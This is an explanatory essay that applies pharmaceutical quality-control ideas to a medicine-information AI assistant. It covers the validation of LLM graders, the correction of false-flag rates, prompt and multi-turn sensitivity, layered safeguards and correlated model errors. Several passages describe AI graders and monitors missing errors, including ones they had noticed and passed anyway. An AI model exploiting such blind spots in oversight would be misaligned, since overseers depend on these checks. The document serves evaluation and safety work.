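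When the graders saw only the agent's final answer, they scored about zero and flagged 56% of the correct records. They averaged 0.75 when they could see the agent's actions, its reasoning and the patient data. Repeated gradings agreed 93.4% of the time. Harmless edits made little difference, but showing the graders the agent's reasoning lowered their score on misreported clinical values by 0.18, which is a failure of specificity in ICH's sense. Ghafouri reviewed 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the grader had noted that a value contradicted the record but passed it anyway. MedGemma, the only model with medical tuning, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five models missed none.

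The assistant's grader should therefore see the leaflet as well as the answer. The grader's spiking study should also include small overdoses, since a tenfold error is easy to notice.

ICH recommends supplementing a method that is not specific enough with a second, ideally one that works on a different principle. Combining methods helped in Ghafouri's study. The rule-based checker caught every tenfold dose error and every skipped laboratory check but none of the wrong medical codes, all of which were caught by a majority vote of the graders. The checker found 71% of the errors and the majority vote 87%; together they found 97%. For the assistant, a short program could extract the dose and compare it with the leaflet, and a language model could handle answers worded too unusually for the program.

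For methods that depend on a statistical model, ICH also requires the reference method to perform at least as well as the method it checks. Two pharmacists with a leaflet meet that standard when checking doses, but a panel that agrees three times in four does not meet it when judging manipulation, at least if the grader is supposed to do better than that.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose the assistant's true failure rate is 0.1%, right at the limit, and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 0.5% of good answers. Of 10,000 answers in a day, 10 are bad, and the grader flags 9 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 9,990 good ones. That makes about 59 flags, or 0.59% of answers, and only about 15% of them are real failures. Treating the flag rate as the failure rate would therefore overstate failures about sixfold.

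This grader is good by current standards, as Ghafouri's six graders had false-alarm rates of 1% to 14%. Even if 1% of records contained errors, only a quarter of the best grader's warnings would be correct.

If θ is the true failure rate, s the grader's catch rate and f its false-alarm rate, the share of answers it flags is

p = θs + (1 − θ)f,

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

Here that is (0.59% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%), or 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for AI failure rates. The correction is accurate if the health service knows s and f exactly, but the service has to estimate both from answers that pharmacists have marked. When the failure rate is low, a small error in f causes a large relative error in the result.

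| Actual catch rate | Actual false-alarm rate | Failure rate implied by 0.59% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 0.10% |
| 80% | 0.5% | 0.11% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 0.21% |
| 90% | 0.6% | Below zero |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. Without their small-sample adjustment, and rewritten for failures, the variance of the corrected rate is roughly

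[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₁ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₂] / (s − f)²,

where n is the number of answers graded, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of good and bad answers that pharmacists marked to test the grader. With 100,000 graded answers, 2,000 marked good ones and 200 marked bad ones, the 95% margin is about 0.35 percentage points either way. The corrected rate could be anything from zero to 0.45%, which is no use for checking a limit of 0.1%. About 98% of the variance comes from the uncertainty about f, so grading another million answers would hardly help.

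To narrow the margin to 0.05 points, pharmacists would have to mark about 95,000 good answers. Without the grader, they would need to mark only about 15,000 of the assistant's answers, chosen at random. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected grader beats human marking for the same amount of human effort. A grader that is right 99% of the time on both good and bad answers meets their condition only if the failure rate is above about 1%. None of the seven graders they checked against this condition met it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

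A better way to use the grader is to have pharmacists read every answer it flags. Over ten days they would read 590 answers and confirm about 90 failures. Dividing by the 90% catch rate gives 100 failures in 100,000 answers, or 0.1%, with a margin of about 0.02 percentage points. False alarms would still take time to read but would no longer distort the estimate. The catch rate may be too high, however, because it is based on planted errors, which could be easier to spot than natural ones. Pharmacists should also read some unflagged answers, but real misses are so rare (about 1 in 10,000) that a sample of a few thousand would probably contain none. The planted errors therefore need to be realistic.

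Either method also assumes that the grader performs as it did when the pharmacists tested it. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a grader's accuracy can depend on which model's answers it is marking. On biology questions, the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate was 0.18 when the grader Gemma 4 31B marked one model's answers and 0.53 when it marked another's. In one comparison, reusing error rates measured on one model's answers led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. So if the supplier replaces the model inside the assistant, the health service has to validate its grader again, even if the grader is unchanged.

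### How well graders agree with experts

Most published studies report agreement, the share of items on which the grader and an expert give the same verdict. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), for example, reports 95.4% agreement between a model grader and trained annotators over 3,864 items. But even a poor grader can reach high agreement when most items pass. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, tested graders on a set in which physicians had passed 77% of the items. A grader that passed everything would have agreed with the physicians on 77% of items, so the paper reports agreement on failed items separately. For the medicine-information assistant, a grader that never flagged anything would agree with the pharmacists on 99.9% of answers.

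A fairer standard is how well experts agree with one another on the same task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 as graders with physicians on five clinical tasks. On three tasks, the best grader agreed with physicians as often as they agreed with one another, or slightly more often (91% against 88% on emergency cases, for example). On the other two it fell short, at 87% against 92% and 84% against 95%. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with the physicians 68% of the time and the other two models 30% or less, although all three had the same scoring instructions. Newer models may well do better, but a health service would have to check that on its own task.

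Training on a small number of scored cases can close some of the gap. Buckley and colleagues trained a much smaller open model on 2 to 46 physician-scored cases per task, which raised its agreement by 4 to 15 percentage points. Putting scored examples in the model's instructions instead of training it did not help consistently.

Graders also rarely decline to judge. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians declined more often as questions became harder, while seven of nine graders declined in about 0.5% of cases or fewer. A grader that does well on one attribute may also do badly on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five graders matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating a grader separately for each. Drug makers similarly do not expect a test for strength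 to measure dissolution.

### The impurity nobody looked for

Valsartan is a medicine for high blood pressure and heart failure. In June 2018 a manufacturer told European regulators that its valsartan contained N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which probably causes cancer in people. Manufacturers routinely tested this approved medicine, but the contamination may have been present in finished lots for up to four years, according to the FDA's *Laboratory analysis of valsartan products*.

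The European Medicines Agency's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025) explains how a clean-up step created a new hazard. The process used chemicals called azides, and manufacturers destroyed the leftover azides with sodium nitrite. The solvent, dimethylformamide, can break down into dimethylamine, which reacts with nitrite to form NDMA.

No specification set a limit for NDMA, and routine testing did not cover it. Two senior FDA officials, quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, wrote that "Neither regulators nor industry fully understood how NDMA or NDEA could form" in this process (NDEA is a related impurity). The FDA's laboratory developed its test for NDMA in valsartan after the recall. The harm was probably small. The FDA's worst-case estimate was one extra cancer among 8,000 people who took the highest dose from the recalled batches every day for four years.

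The tablets could meet every listed attribute and still contain NDMA, so measuring those attributes better would not have helped. Graders have the same limitation. Hisada and colleagues acknowledge that marking against set criteria can miss errors nobody anticipated. In Ghafouri's study, the original benchmark's grader passed all 38 records in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check, because its rules covered the order but not the check that should have come before it. The assistant could likewise get every dose right and still tell people with serious symptoms that they need not see a doctor.

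From 2019 the regulators told companies to work out from their ingredients and process steps whether nitrosamines, the family that includes NDMA, could form. Companies had to test where there was a risk and fix the process where the test was positive. The regulators also set limits meant to keep the added lifetime risk of cancer below 1 in 100,000. Like valsartan, ranitidine contained NDMA, which seems to form as ranitidine ages, and the EU suspended ranitidine medicines in 2020.

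An AI developer can copy this approach only in part. A chemist can predict from the reagents what might form, but nobody can yet reliably predict a language model's hazards from its training data and instructions. The health service would have to rely more on complaints, and on pharmacists who read random answers without a checklist and look for anything wrong. The FDA had to collect tablets and invent a chemical test, but if the service has kept its logs, it can search every past answer for a new hazard as soon as somebody has thought of it and validated a grader for it.

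## Design space and the limits of tested conditions

Even a good grader measures the assistant only under the conditions of the test. If pharmacists test single questions in English, the failure rate they find may not hold for the tenth question of a conversation in Polish. Drug makers face a similar problem when they want to run a process slightly hotter or longer than they did in development, and their most ambitious solution is the design space.

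ICH defines a design space as the combination and interaction of input variables and process parameters "that have been demonstrated to provide assurance of quality". Input variables include properties of the materials, such as how much water a powder contains. Process parameters are settings, such as the drying temperature. The company proposes the design space and the regulator assesses it. After approval, the company can adjust its settings anywhere inside the space without this counting as a change. Moving outside the space does count as a change, and normally starts a regulatory process for changes after approval. A design space is optional, and many companies keep their settings fixed.

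ICH says that a combination of proven acceptable ranges is not a design space, because a company finds each range by varying one parameter while holding the others constant. Suppose every batch is good when the company dries a fairly dry powder at temperatures from 60 to 100°C, and when it dries powders of different wetness at 60°C. It still hasn't tested a wet powder at 100°C. It can't assume that batch would also be good, because moisture and temperature may interact. In one of ICH's examples they do, and the effect of one on an impurity depends on the other.

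The boundary of a design space often marks only where the experiments stopped, so a process outside it may work well, but nobody has shown that it does. The boundary need not be the edge of failure, the point beyond which the product cannot meet its limits. ICH considers finding that edge helpful but does not require it.

Makers of automated vehicles use a related term, the operational design domain, for the conditions in which automated driving is meant to work, such as motorways in dry weather. An engineer can define one before any testing, and it mostly describes surroundings that the manufacturer cannot control. A design space also covers the settings that the manufacturer chooses, and it includes only conditions supported by evidence. The medicine-information assistant needs elements of both, because its operator controls the model's temperature setting but not the questions the public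 asks.

### How manufacturers build a design space

The company starts by listing every factor that might affect quality, from the spray rate to the operator's training. It ranks the factors by how likely each is to cause a problem, how serious the problem would be, and how easily somebody would notice it. It then runs designed experiments, which vary the high-ranking factors together in a planned pattern instead of one at a time.

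From the results, a statistician fits an equation called a response surface. With two factors, x₁ and x₂, it usually has the form

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂ + b₁₁x₁² + b₂₂x₂²,

where y is a quality attribute, such as the percentage of the drug that dissolves in 30 minutes. The term with x₁x₂ captures the interaction, and the squared terms let the surface curve. There are only six coefficients, so a dozen or so well-chosen batches can be enough to estimate them. The equation then predicts y for settings that nobody has tried, as long as they lie within the region of the experiments.

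ICH gives an example with two parameters of granulation, the step that turns powder into granules for pressing. The aim is dissolution above 80%. Parameter 2 can be anything from 0 to 1.5 when parameter 1 is 46, and parameter 1 can be anything from 43 to 54 when parameter 2 is 0.8. Treating these as independent ranges would allow 54 together with 1.5, a combination that neither range covers. The full region of acceptable settings has a curved edge. ICH also draws a rectangle inside it, from 44 to 53 for parameter 1 and from 0 to 1.1 for parameter 2, which excludes some acceptable settings but is easier for operators to follow.

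### Why average results overstate the safe region

A response surface usually predicts the average result, and individual batches vary around that average. At a setting where average dissolution is exactly 80%, about half the batches fall below 80%. If batches vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the average must be about 83.3% for 95% of them to reach 80%.

Pharmaceutical Technology's *Statistical Considerations in Design Space Development (Part III of III)* (2010), by statisticians from several drug companies, works through an example in which an impurity must not exceed 1%. The fitted average impurity reaches 1% when one factor is set to 0.49 on a coded scale. Three of six batches made at about that setting exceeded the limit. The statisticians therefore add a margin for uncertainty and cap the factor at −0.08, which cuts its allowed range by more than a third.

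The error grows with the number of attributes. In another of ICH's examples, the design space is the overlap between the region of good dissolution and the region of acceptable friability (how much a tablet crumbles). If both regions are based on averages and the two attributes vary independently, a batch made at the corner where both averages are at their limits has a 25% chance of passing.

Pharma Manufacturing's *What Your ICH Q8 Design Space Needs* (2010) proposes a better definition. For each combination of settings x, calculate P(x), the probability that the next batch will meet all its limits at once. The design space is then every x for which

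P(x) ≥ R,

where R is a chosen reliability, such as 95%. The calculation allows for three kinds of uncertainty: random variation between batches, variation in things the company does not fully control (such as raw materials and humidity), and doubt about the coefficients of the equation. The results can be sobering. In an early study of a chemical synthesis with four factors and four limits, even the best settings had only a 60–70% chance of meeting every limit. A later analysis of the same data suggested that a larger experiment and 30% less process variation would bring that to 95% or more.

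### Attempting one for the assistant

This definition applies fairly well to the assistant. The health service chooses the settings, the users' questions are the partly uncontrolled inputs, and token sampling produces the random variation. The health service would look for every combination of settings that keeps the rate of excessive doses below 1 in 1,000.

| Factor | Who sets it | Can a tester interpolate between tested values? |
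|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Operator | Yes, over a modest range |
| Tools switched on | Operator | No, each combination needs a test |
| Standing instructions (system prompt) | Operator | No |
| Conversation length | User, up to any cap the operator sets | With care |
| Language | User | No, each language needs a test |
| Wording of the question | User | No |

If the health service adds the user's age group, the medicine, the user's other illnesses and the load on the server, it has ten factors. At three levels each, these give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate for one combination is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 runs without a failure. Testing every combination this way would take about 177 million runs, which is 48 years of the assistant's normal output.

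However, chemists with ten factors face the same 59,049 combinations and don't test them all. A response surface for ten factors has only 66 coefficients, so they can estimate them from a manageable number of batches. This works because a physical process usually changes smoothly. If tablets dissolve well with 10% and with 12% water, they will probably dissolve well with 11%.

A language model's temperature setting also behaves this way. With candidate tokens scored 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the third is 1.6% at a temperature of 0.5, 5.2% at 0.75 and 9% at 1. But there is no halfway point between the instructions "Check the leaflet before you answer" and "Never guess a dose", and no reason to expect a third instruction to perform somewhere between them. A language model turns text into numbers internally, and *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses this to treat the model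 as a mathematical function and explain why its output shifts when the prompt changes. That explanation does not guarantee how the model will behave across a region of possible prompts. Process Development Forum, a site for process engineers, maintains that process knowledge is useful only in the form of an equation, and the health service has no such equation for its instructions.

The assistant's results are also less informative than a chemist's. If 81% of a tablet dissolves in the allowed time, the chemist knows that it passed and that it was near the limit. Checking that the assistant gave a correct dose doesn't show how close it came to giving a wrong one.

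### What happens when two instructions meet

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment of the right kind. It tested eight language models on 230 questions from adults about paracetamol and ibuprofen, many of them taken from Reddit. The correct answer to each was "yes", "no" or "there isn't enough information". The models received the questions alone, with a checklist (drug strength, earlier doses, time elapsed, missing information), with facts from the medicine's label, and with both the checklist and the facts. The researchers ran each question five times and took the most common answer. The table gives the false approval rate, the share of the 114 forbidden doses that a model allowed, for three of the models.

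| Model | Question alone | Checklist | Label facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.9% | 9.6% | 28.9% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.8% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 14.9% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 14.9% | 5.3% | 14.9% | 12.3% |

When tested separately on Qwen2.5-7B, the checklist appears to work very well and the label facts appear harmless. Adding the two effects gives an expected figure of 9.6% with both, but the actual figure is 23.7%. Proven acceptable ranges miss this kind of interaction, which here involves just two factors, each either present or absent.

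The checklist also had a cost. GPT-5.4-mini approved no forbidden doses with it, but its overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 30.9%, slightly worse than answering "yes" every time. Suppose a health service wanted fewer than 10% false approvals and at least 50% accuracy, which are very lenient limits. None of the 32 combinations of model and prompt meets both, so the design space would be empty. (None of the eight is among the strongest models now available, and a better one might well have a region that passes.)

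### Small changes in wording

Users will phrase the same question in many ways, so the operator needs to know how much the wording matters. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models, up to GPT-4.1, factual and mathematical questions along with paraphrases checked for identical meaning. They used deterministic decoding so that random sampling would not affect the results. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 percentage points, but up to 23% of questions went from right to wrong or the reverse, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting results.

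*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found a more one-sided effect on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. Of 34 models, 28 did worse on paraphrased questions than on the originals and one did better, though their ranking stayed much the same.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested 12 prompt templates on seven models and attributed much of the reported sensitivity to crude scoring rather than to a fault in the models. For example, a program that looks for "4,000 mg" will mark "four grams" wrong. They concluded that modern models handle different templates better than people had believed. This objection applies less to Faghih and colleagues, who counted equivalent numbers as the same answer. Some evidence also suggests that the problem shrinks as models improve. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt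 Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models and found less sensitivity in larger ones and in those with supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers).

More recent models can still react sharply to small changes in a prompt. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of results on gene activity and asked each for a ranked list of 20 genes, using two prompts that differed slightly in emphasis. Each model was almost perfectly consistent when she repeated a prompt. Between the two prompts, the overlap (genes on both lists as a share of all the genes listed) was 0.74 for GPT-5.2, 0.08 for Gemini 3 and 1 for Claude Opus 4.5. If both lists had the full 20 genes, an overlap of 0.08 means they shared only three. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since one prompt stressed statistical significance and the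 other the size of the effect. But a person editing the assistant's instructions could easily make a change that small without thinking of it as a change.

How much the effect of wording matters depends on what the health service claims. If it claims only an average failure rate over the questions people ask, a shift of a few points due to wording is tolerable, and a test on real users' questions already includes that variation. Claiming a design space is stronger, because it means that results are good at every point inside the space. A model that answers a question correctly but gets a paraphrase wrong does not meet that claim, whatever its average failure rate.

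### Long conversations

Conversation length looks more promising as a factor because it is a number and the operator can cap it, but performance falls quickly as conversations get longer. According to *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), Laban and colleagues found in 2025 that performance dropped by an average of 39% across six tasks when users revealed the details over several messages instead of all at once. Models tended to answer too early and then rely on their own mistakes.

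Models also do worse on medical questions as a conversation goes on. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' conversations and scored their answers out of 100. GPT-5 fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku, which started at 72.3, lost 25 points over the same span. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three clinical benchmarks, presenting the possible answers one after another instead of together. This reduced the models' ability to reach the right answer, or to resist wrong suggestions, by up to 30% on average and by 65% in some models.

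Using a stronger model doesn't necessarily stop accuracy from falling over successive turns. In *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026), where the model has to keep to a growing list of constraints, gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% accuracy at the first turn to 40% at the tenth, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 72% to 6%. Part of the drop comes from the growing number of constraints, since a model that kept each constraint 93% of the time, independently, would keep all ten only 48% of the time.

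The assistant's search tool would probably prevent only part of the loss from splitting a question across messages. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found an average relative loss of 17% across ten models without search. With search, the loss was 11.7% if the query included the user's earlier messages and 16.3% if it used only the latest one. How the operator builds the search query is therefore another factor, and it interacts with conversation length.

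*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested a possible remedy, replacing the conversation history with a summary of the current state. Three older models tracked things like warehouse stock over 100 turns, with question difficulty held constant. When the models saw the whole conversation, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. When a program replaced the conversation with a correct summary, accuracy stayed 52 to 59 points higher. Replies in the failing conversations remained nearly as coherent as before, so a reader without the right answers might not have noticed the decline.

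The health service could copy this by starting afresh with each question and passing on only a short record of confirmed facts, such as the user's age and the doses taken so far. Şenol's summaries were always correct because a program calculated them from known data. The assistant would have to get its facts from the user, and should ask the user to confirm them, because a wrong entry would affect every later answer.

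### Describing the inputs instead

Draft Annex 22 contains a more modest idea than the design space. PIC/S calls it the input sample space, a description of the data a model will receive, including common and rare variations and likely errors. A process expert must approve the description before acceptance testing. The manufacturer divides the space into subgroups where that makes sense, for example by site, equipment, material or defect type. Test data must include enough cases from every subgroup for adequate statistical confidence, and the acceptance criteria can differ between subgroups.

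The manufacturer samples from each subgroup and claims a rate for that subgroup. This requires no equation and no assumption about what happens between tested points. If the assistant had 20 subgroups, the health service would need about 60,000 clean runs in total to support a limit of 1 in 1,000 in each subgroup, compared with 177 million for the full grid of combinations.

Checking subgroups separately also reveals failures that an overall average hides. Suppose 2% of questions are in Polish, and the assistant gives an excessive dose in 4% of those answers but never in any other language. Its overall failure rate is 0.08%, which meets the limit, but Polish speakers as a group still receive eight answers a day with an excessive dose.

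In Sachin Bhandari's case in Pharmaceutical Online, nobody had defined the subgroups for the AI tool that sorted a drug company's deviations by risk. The tool read a description of the incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions, and proposed a risk level and the content of a corrective plan. It was trained on data from a sterile site, but the company used it at a packaging site without treating the site as a factor. If the company had approved the tool only for the sterile site, using it elsewhere would have counted as a change. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data was not used to train it.

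The tool also handled unfamiliar input poorly, giving incidents a lower rating when it recognized no words in them. The draft's "undecided" outcome for low-confidence cases could have sent those incidents to a person instead.

For a language model, though, confidence is a poor trigger for referring a question to a pharmacist. Kousar and colleagues asked their models how confident they were and found only modest differences between right and wrong answers. When questions lacked essential information, the models recognised this in anywhere from 7% of cases (Mistral-7B) to 79% (GPT-5.6-terra). It is safer to screen questions before the model answers. A separate check could let through only questions that are in English, name a medicine on an approved list and concern an adult, and pass the rest to a pharmacist. The check would also make mistakes, so it would need its own test, with plenty of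 questions that fall just outside these limits.

An open assistant still cannot fully meet the draft's wording, because nobody can describe "all common and rare variations" of what the public might type. The health service can describe the variations it has seen, and PIC/S would also have it monitor after release for inputs that drift outside them.

### Which systems could have a design space

The best candidates for a design space are systems whose important conditions the operator can measure and control, such as a camera that inspects vials. The manufacturer can vary the brightness of the light and the speed of the line, measure how many defects the camera misses, and fit a surface to the results, much as a chemist would. The manufacturer still has to test each type of defect separately, but it could reasonably claim the freedom to adjust the light within a stated range.

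A language model with a short menu of inputs could also qualify. If users of the assistant could not type anything and only chose from 50 medicines, four age groups, three answers about kidney and liver disease, and two languages, there would be 1,200 combinations. At 2,995 runs each, a full test would take about 3.6 million runs, and a short program could check most of the doses against the leaflet. The operator could test every permitted input, so it would not need to interpolate. But with a menu this short, an ordinary program could look up the dose, and it would be simpler to use the language model only to explain the dose, or not at all.

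Free text is hard to bring inside the boundary of tested conditions. Kousar and colleagues also wrote a conventional program that tried to extract the medicine, dose and timing from each question and apply the label's rules. It could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got about a third of those right. A form that asks for the same facts removes the need to extract them, but it turns away people whose situation doesn't fit the form.

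The version of the assistant that answers adults' typed questions in English about a fixed list of medicines, and starts afresh each time, falls between the menu and an open chatbot. It can have a well-described input sample space and a tested failure rate for each subgroup, but not a design space in ICH's sense, because its permitted area contains endless untested wordings and there is no method for predicting their results. The operator might still earn some freedom to adjust numerical settings, such as varying the temperature between 0 and 0.5. Any edit to the standing instructions, however trivial it seems, should count as a change unless the new text is a version the operator has already tested.

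For an open-ended chatbot or an agent with many tools, even the set of possible inputs is mostly guesswork. The operator can measure how the system performs on the uses seen so far, but has little basis for claims about how it will perform on new kinds of use.

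## Control strategy and layered safeguards

An operator who cannot get a model's failure rate low enough by choosing good conditions can add checks around the model. Drug makers plan such checks together as a control strategy. Herwig, Piriou and Zahel (2025) explain in *Toward a Holistic Control Strategy* that ICH uses the term for the controls a company plans from its knowledge of the product and process to assure process performance and product quality.

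A company making paracetamol tablets might test each delivery of powder for purity and water content, keep the drying temperature within a range, weigh tablets as they leave the press, and test how a sample from the finished batch dissolves. Each control covers something the others don't. Weighing cannot reveal an impurity, and a test on a few finished tablets can easily miss a ten-minute fault at the press. ICH encourages companies that understand their sources of variation to move controls earlier in the process and rely less on final tests. In one of its examples, the company weighs tablets during production and measures their drug content with near-infrared light, which can give more assurance of uniformity than the traditional test of finished tablets.

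The medicine-information assistant's input materials are the user's question and the leaflet, and its process settings are the model version, the standing instructions and the temperature. An in-process check could confirm that the search tool found the right leaflet, and the filter performs the final test. If most excessive doses occur because the search tool fetches the leaflet for a different strength, fixing the search will help more than adding a second filter. Herwig and colleagues complain that companies usually develop controls for one manufacturing step at a time and neglect the whole chain. AI developers can make the same mistake by listing safeguards without measuring their combined effect.

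### How drug makers count virus removal

Manufacturers of biological medicines measure the combined effect of their safeguards, at least for viruses. They grow these medicines in living cells, which can carry viruses that tests fail to detect, so they have to show that their purification process would remove or inactivate any virus present. ICH guideline Q5A(R2), which EMA publishes for Europe, describes the method.

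Nobody may bring a virus into the factory for this purpose, so a separate laboratory builds a small copy of one purification step and matches it to the real one in temperature, flow and contact time. The laboratory adds a large, known amount of virus, runs the step, and measures how much virus is left. The result is a log reduction:

log reduction = log₁₀(virus before / virus after).

A fall from 10 million infectious units to 1,000 is a log reduction of 4. A step is generally effective if it achieves about 4 or more in at least two independent experiments. Steps that achieve 1 to 3 still contribute, but the company should not count a reduction below 1 unless it can justify doing so.

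The company then adds up the log reductions, which is the same as multiplying the fractions of virus that survive each step. Suppose the raw material for one dose contains 10⁸ virus particles, and three steps achieve log reductions of 5, 4 and 3. The total is 12, so the expected number of particles left is 10⁻⁴ per dose, or an average of one particle per 10,000 doses. Adding more steps would lower this number but never bring it to zero.

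Virus reductions from separate steps can be added together only if each step works as well on the survivors of earlier steps as on fresh virus. Acid and detergent inactivate viruses that have a fatty envelope, while a fine filter holds viruses back by size, so a virus that survives the acid has no special advantage at the filter. The guideline recommends two steps that complement each other like this. A second acid treatment would be a poor choice, because the survivors of the first may be clumped together, and clumping can protect them against heat and other chemicals too. The guideline warns that adding the reductions from similar steps may overstate the total, that laboratory-grown virus may behave differently from natural contamination, and that these studies cannot establish safety by themselves.

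### Safeguards for AI on the same scale

An operator can score an AI safeguard in the same way, by planting errors and counting how many get through. A check that misses 10% of errors has a log reduction of 1, and one that misses 5% has a log reduction of 1.3. In Ghafouri's study of errors planted in patient records, the best combination of checks missed 3%, which is a log reduction of 1.5. Virologists expect an effective step to achieve a log reduction of 4, which for a safeguard would mean missing one error in 10,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the health service would need to plant about 30,000 errors and catch them all. A virologist can put ten million virus particles in a single tube, but somebody has to write or generate each dose error and make it realistic.

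Viruses also differ in a few well-understood ways, such as size and whether they have an envelope. By testing at least three contrasting viruses, preferably resistant ones, a laboratory can learn something about how the process would handle an unidentified virus. AI errors have no comparable classification. A filter's score for catching excessive doses does not show how well it catches missed emergencies, so each type of error needs its own score.

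### What each of seven layers can catch

*Seven Control Layers for LLMs in GMP Decision-Making* (Bechmann and Albrechtsen, 2026) proposes safeguards for language models that would make decisions in drug manufacturing, such as sorting complaints. The operator would choose which of the seven layers each use needs, according to its risk. The table applies the layers to the assistant.

| Layer | In the assistant | What it can catch or prevent | What can get past it |
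|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Input guardrails | Accept only questions about listed medicines | Questions outside the tested range | A permitted question with a mistyped dose |
| 2. Domain knowledge | Fetch the official leaflet | Doses that the model makes up | The right medicine in the wrong strength |
| 3. Model selection | Compare suppliers' models before choosing | A model with a poor record or unannounced updates | Faults that all the candidates share |
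| 4. Fine-tuning | Train on model answers written by pharmacists | Missing units, inconsistent wording | Questions unlike the examples |
| 5. Output guardrails | Compare the dose with the leaflet; ask a second model to judge | Excessive doses, claims without support | Bad advice that contains no number |
| 6. Monitoring | Have pharmacists check a sample; watch for new kinds of question | Patterns, such as repeated errors on one medicine | The errors that users saw first |
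| 7. Explainability and transparency | Log every search, check and answer | The cause of an error, once somebody looks | Any error that nobody investigates |

The framework gives no miss rates, and its layers work in different ways, so an operator cannot simply assign each layer a log reduction and add the seven numbers. Only input and output guardrails, and any human review before an answer goes out, stop bad answers one at a time. Retrieval, model selection and fine-tuning change how often the model produces bad answers. The failure rate that a tester measures on the finished assistant already includes their effect, so giving them separate log reductions would count it twice. Monitoring and logs help the operator find and repair faults, but usually after some users have received the bad answers.

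For an answer that has to pass two checks, the failure rate that reaches the public is

r × m₁ × m₂,

where r is the failure rate before the checks, m₁ is the share of bad answers that the first check misses, and m₂ is the share *of those* that the second also misses. An operator who tests the second check on a fresh set of errors has measured something else.

Suppose two checks each miss 5% of errors when tested alone. If they fail independently, together they miss 0.25%. But if the second check misses 60% of the errors the first missed, together they miss 3%, twelve times as many. On the virologists' scale, the second check then contributes a log reduction of 0.2 instead of 1.3, and ICH's rule would normally exclude it from the total.

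### How often models make the same mistakes

The figure of 60% is realistic for two strong language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean identical errors. For two judges that each err at rate e, with correlation ρ, the share of items on which both err is

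e² + ρe(1 − e).

If two judges each have an error rate of 8% and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on 4.8% of items, so the second judge is wrong on about 60% of the items the first gets wrong.

Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate judges will all be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong. If 2% of the reference answers were wrong, otherwise independent judges of roughly this accuracy would show a correlation of about 0.2, which would explain part of the result but not most of it.

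Other studies find that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. (This differs from the 60% in the example above because it measures how often two wrong models agree, not how often both are wrong.) More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

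Shared errors make voting much less useful than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. He estimates how many independent judges k correlated ones are worth as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

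which for nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 gives 2.2. At that correlation, no number of extra judges could bring the total above 2.6. The questions included many on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be differences of opinion. That explanation is less plausible for *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a multiple-choice test. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

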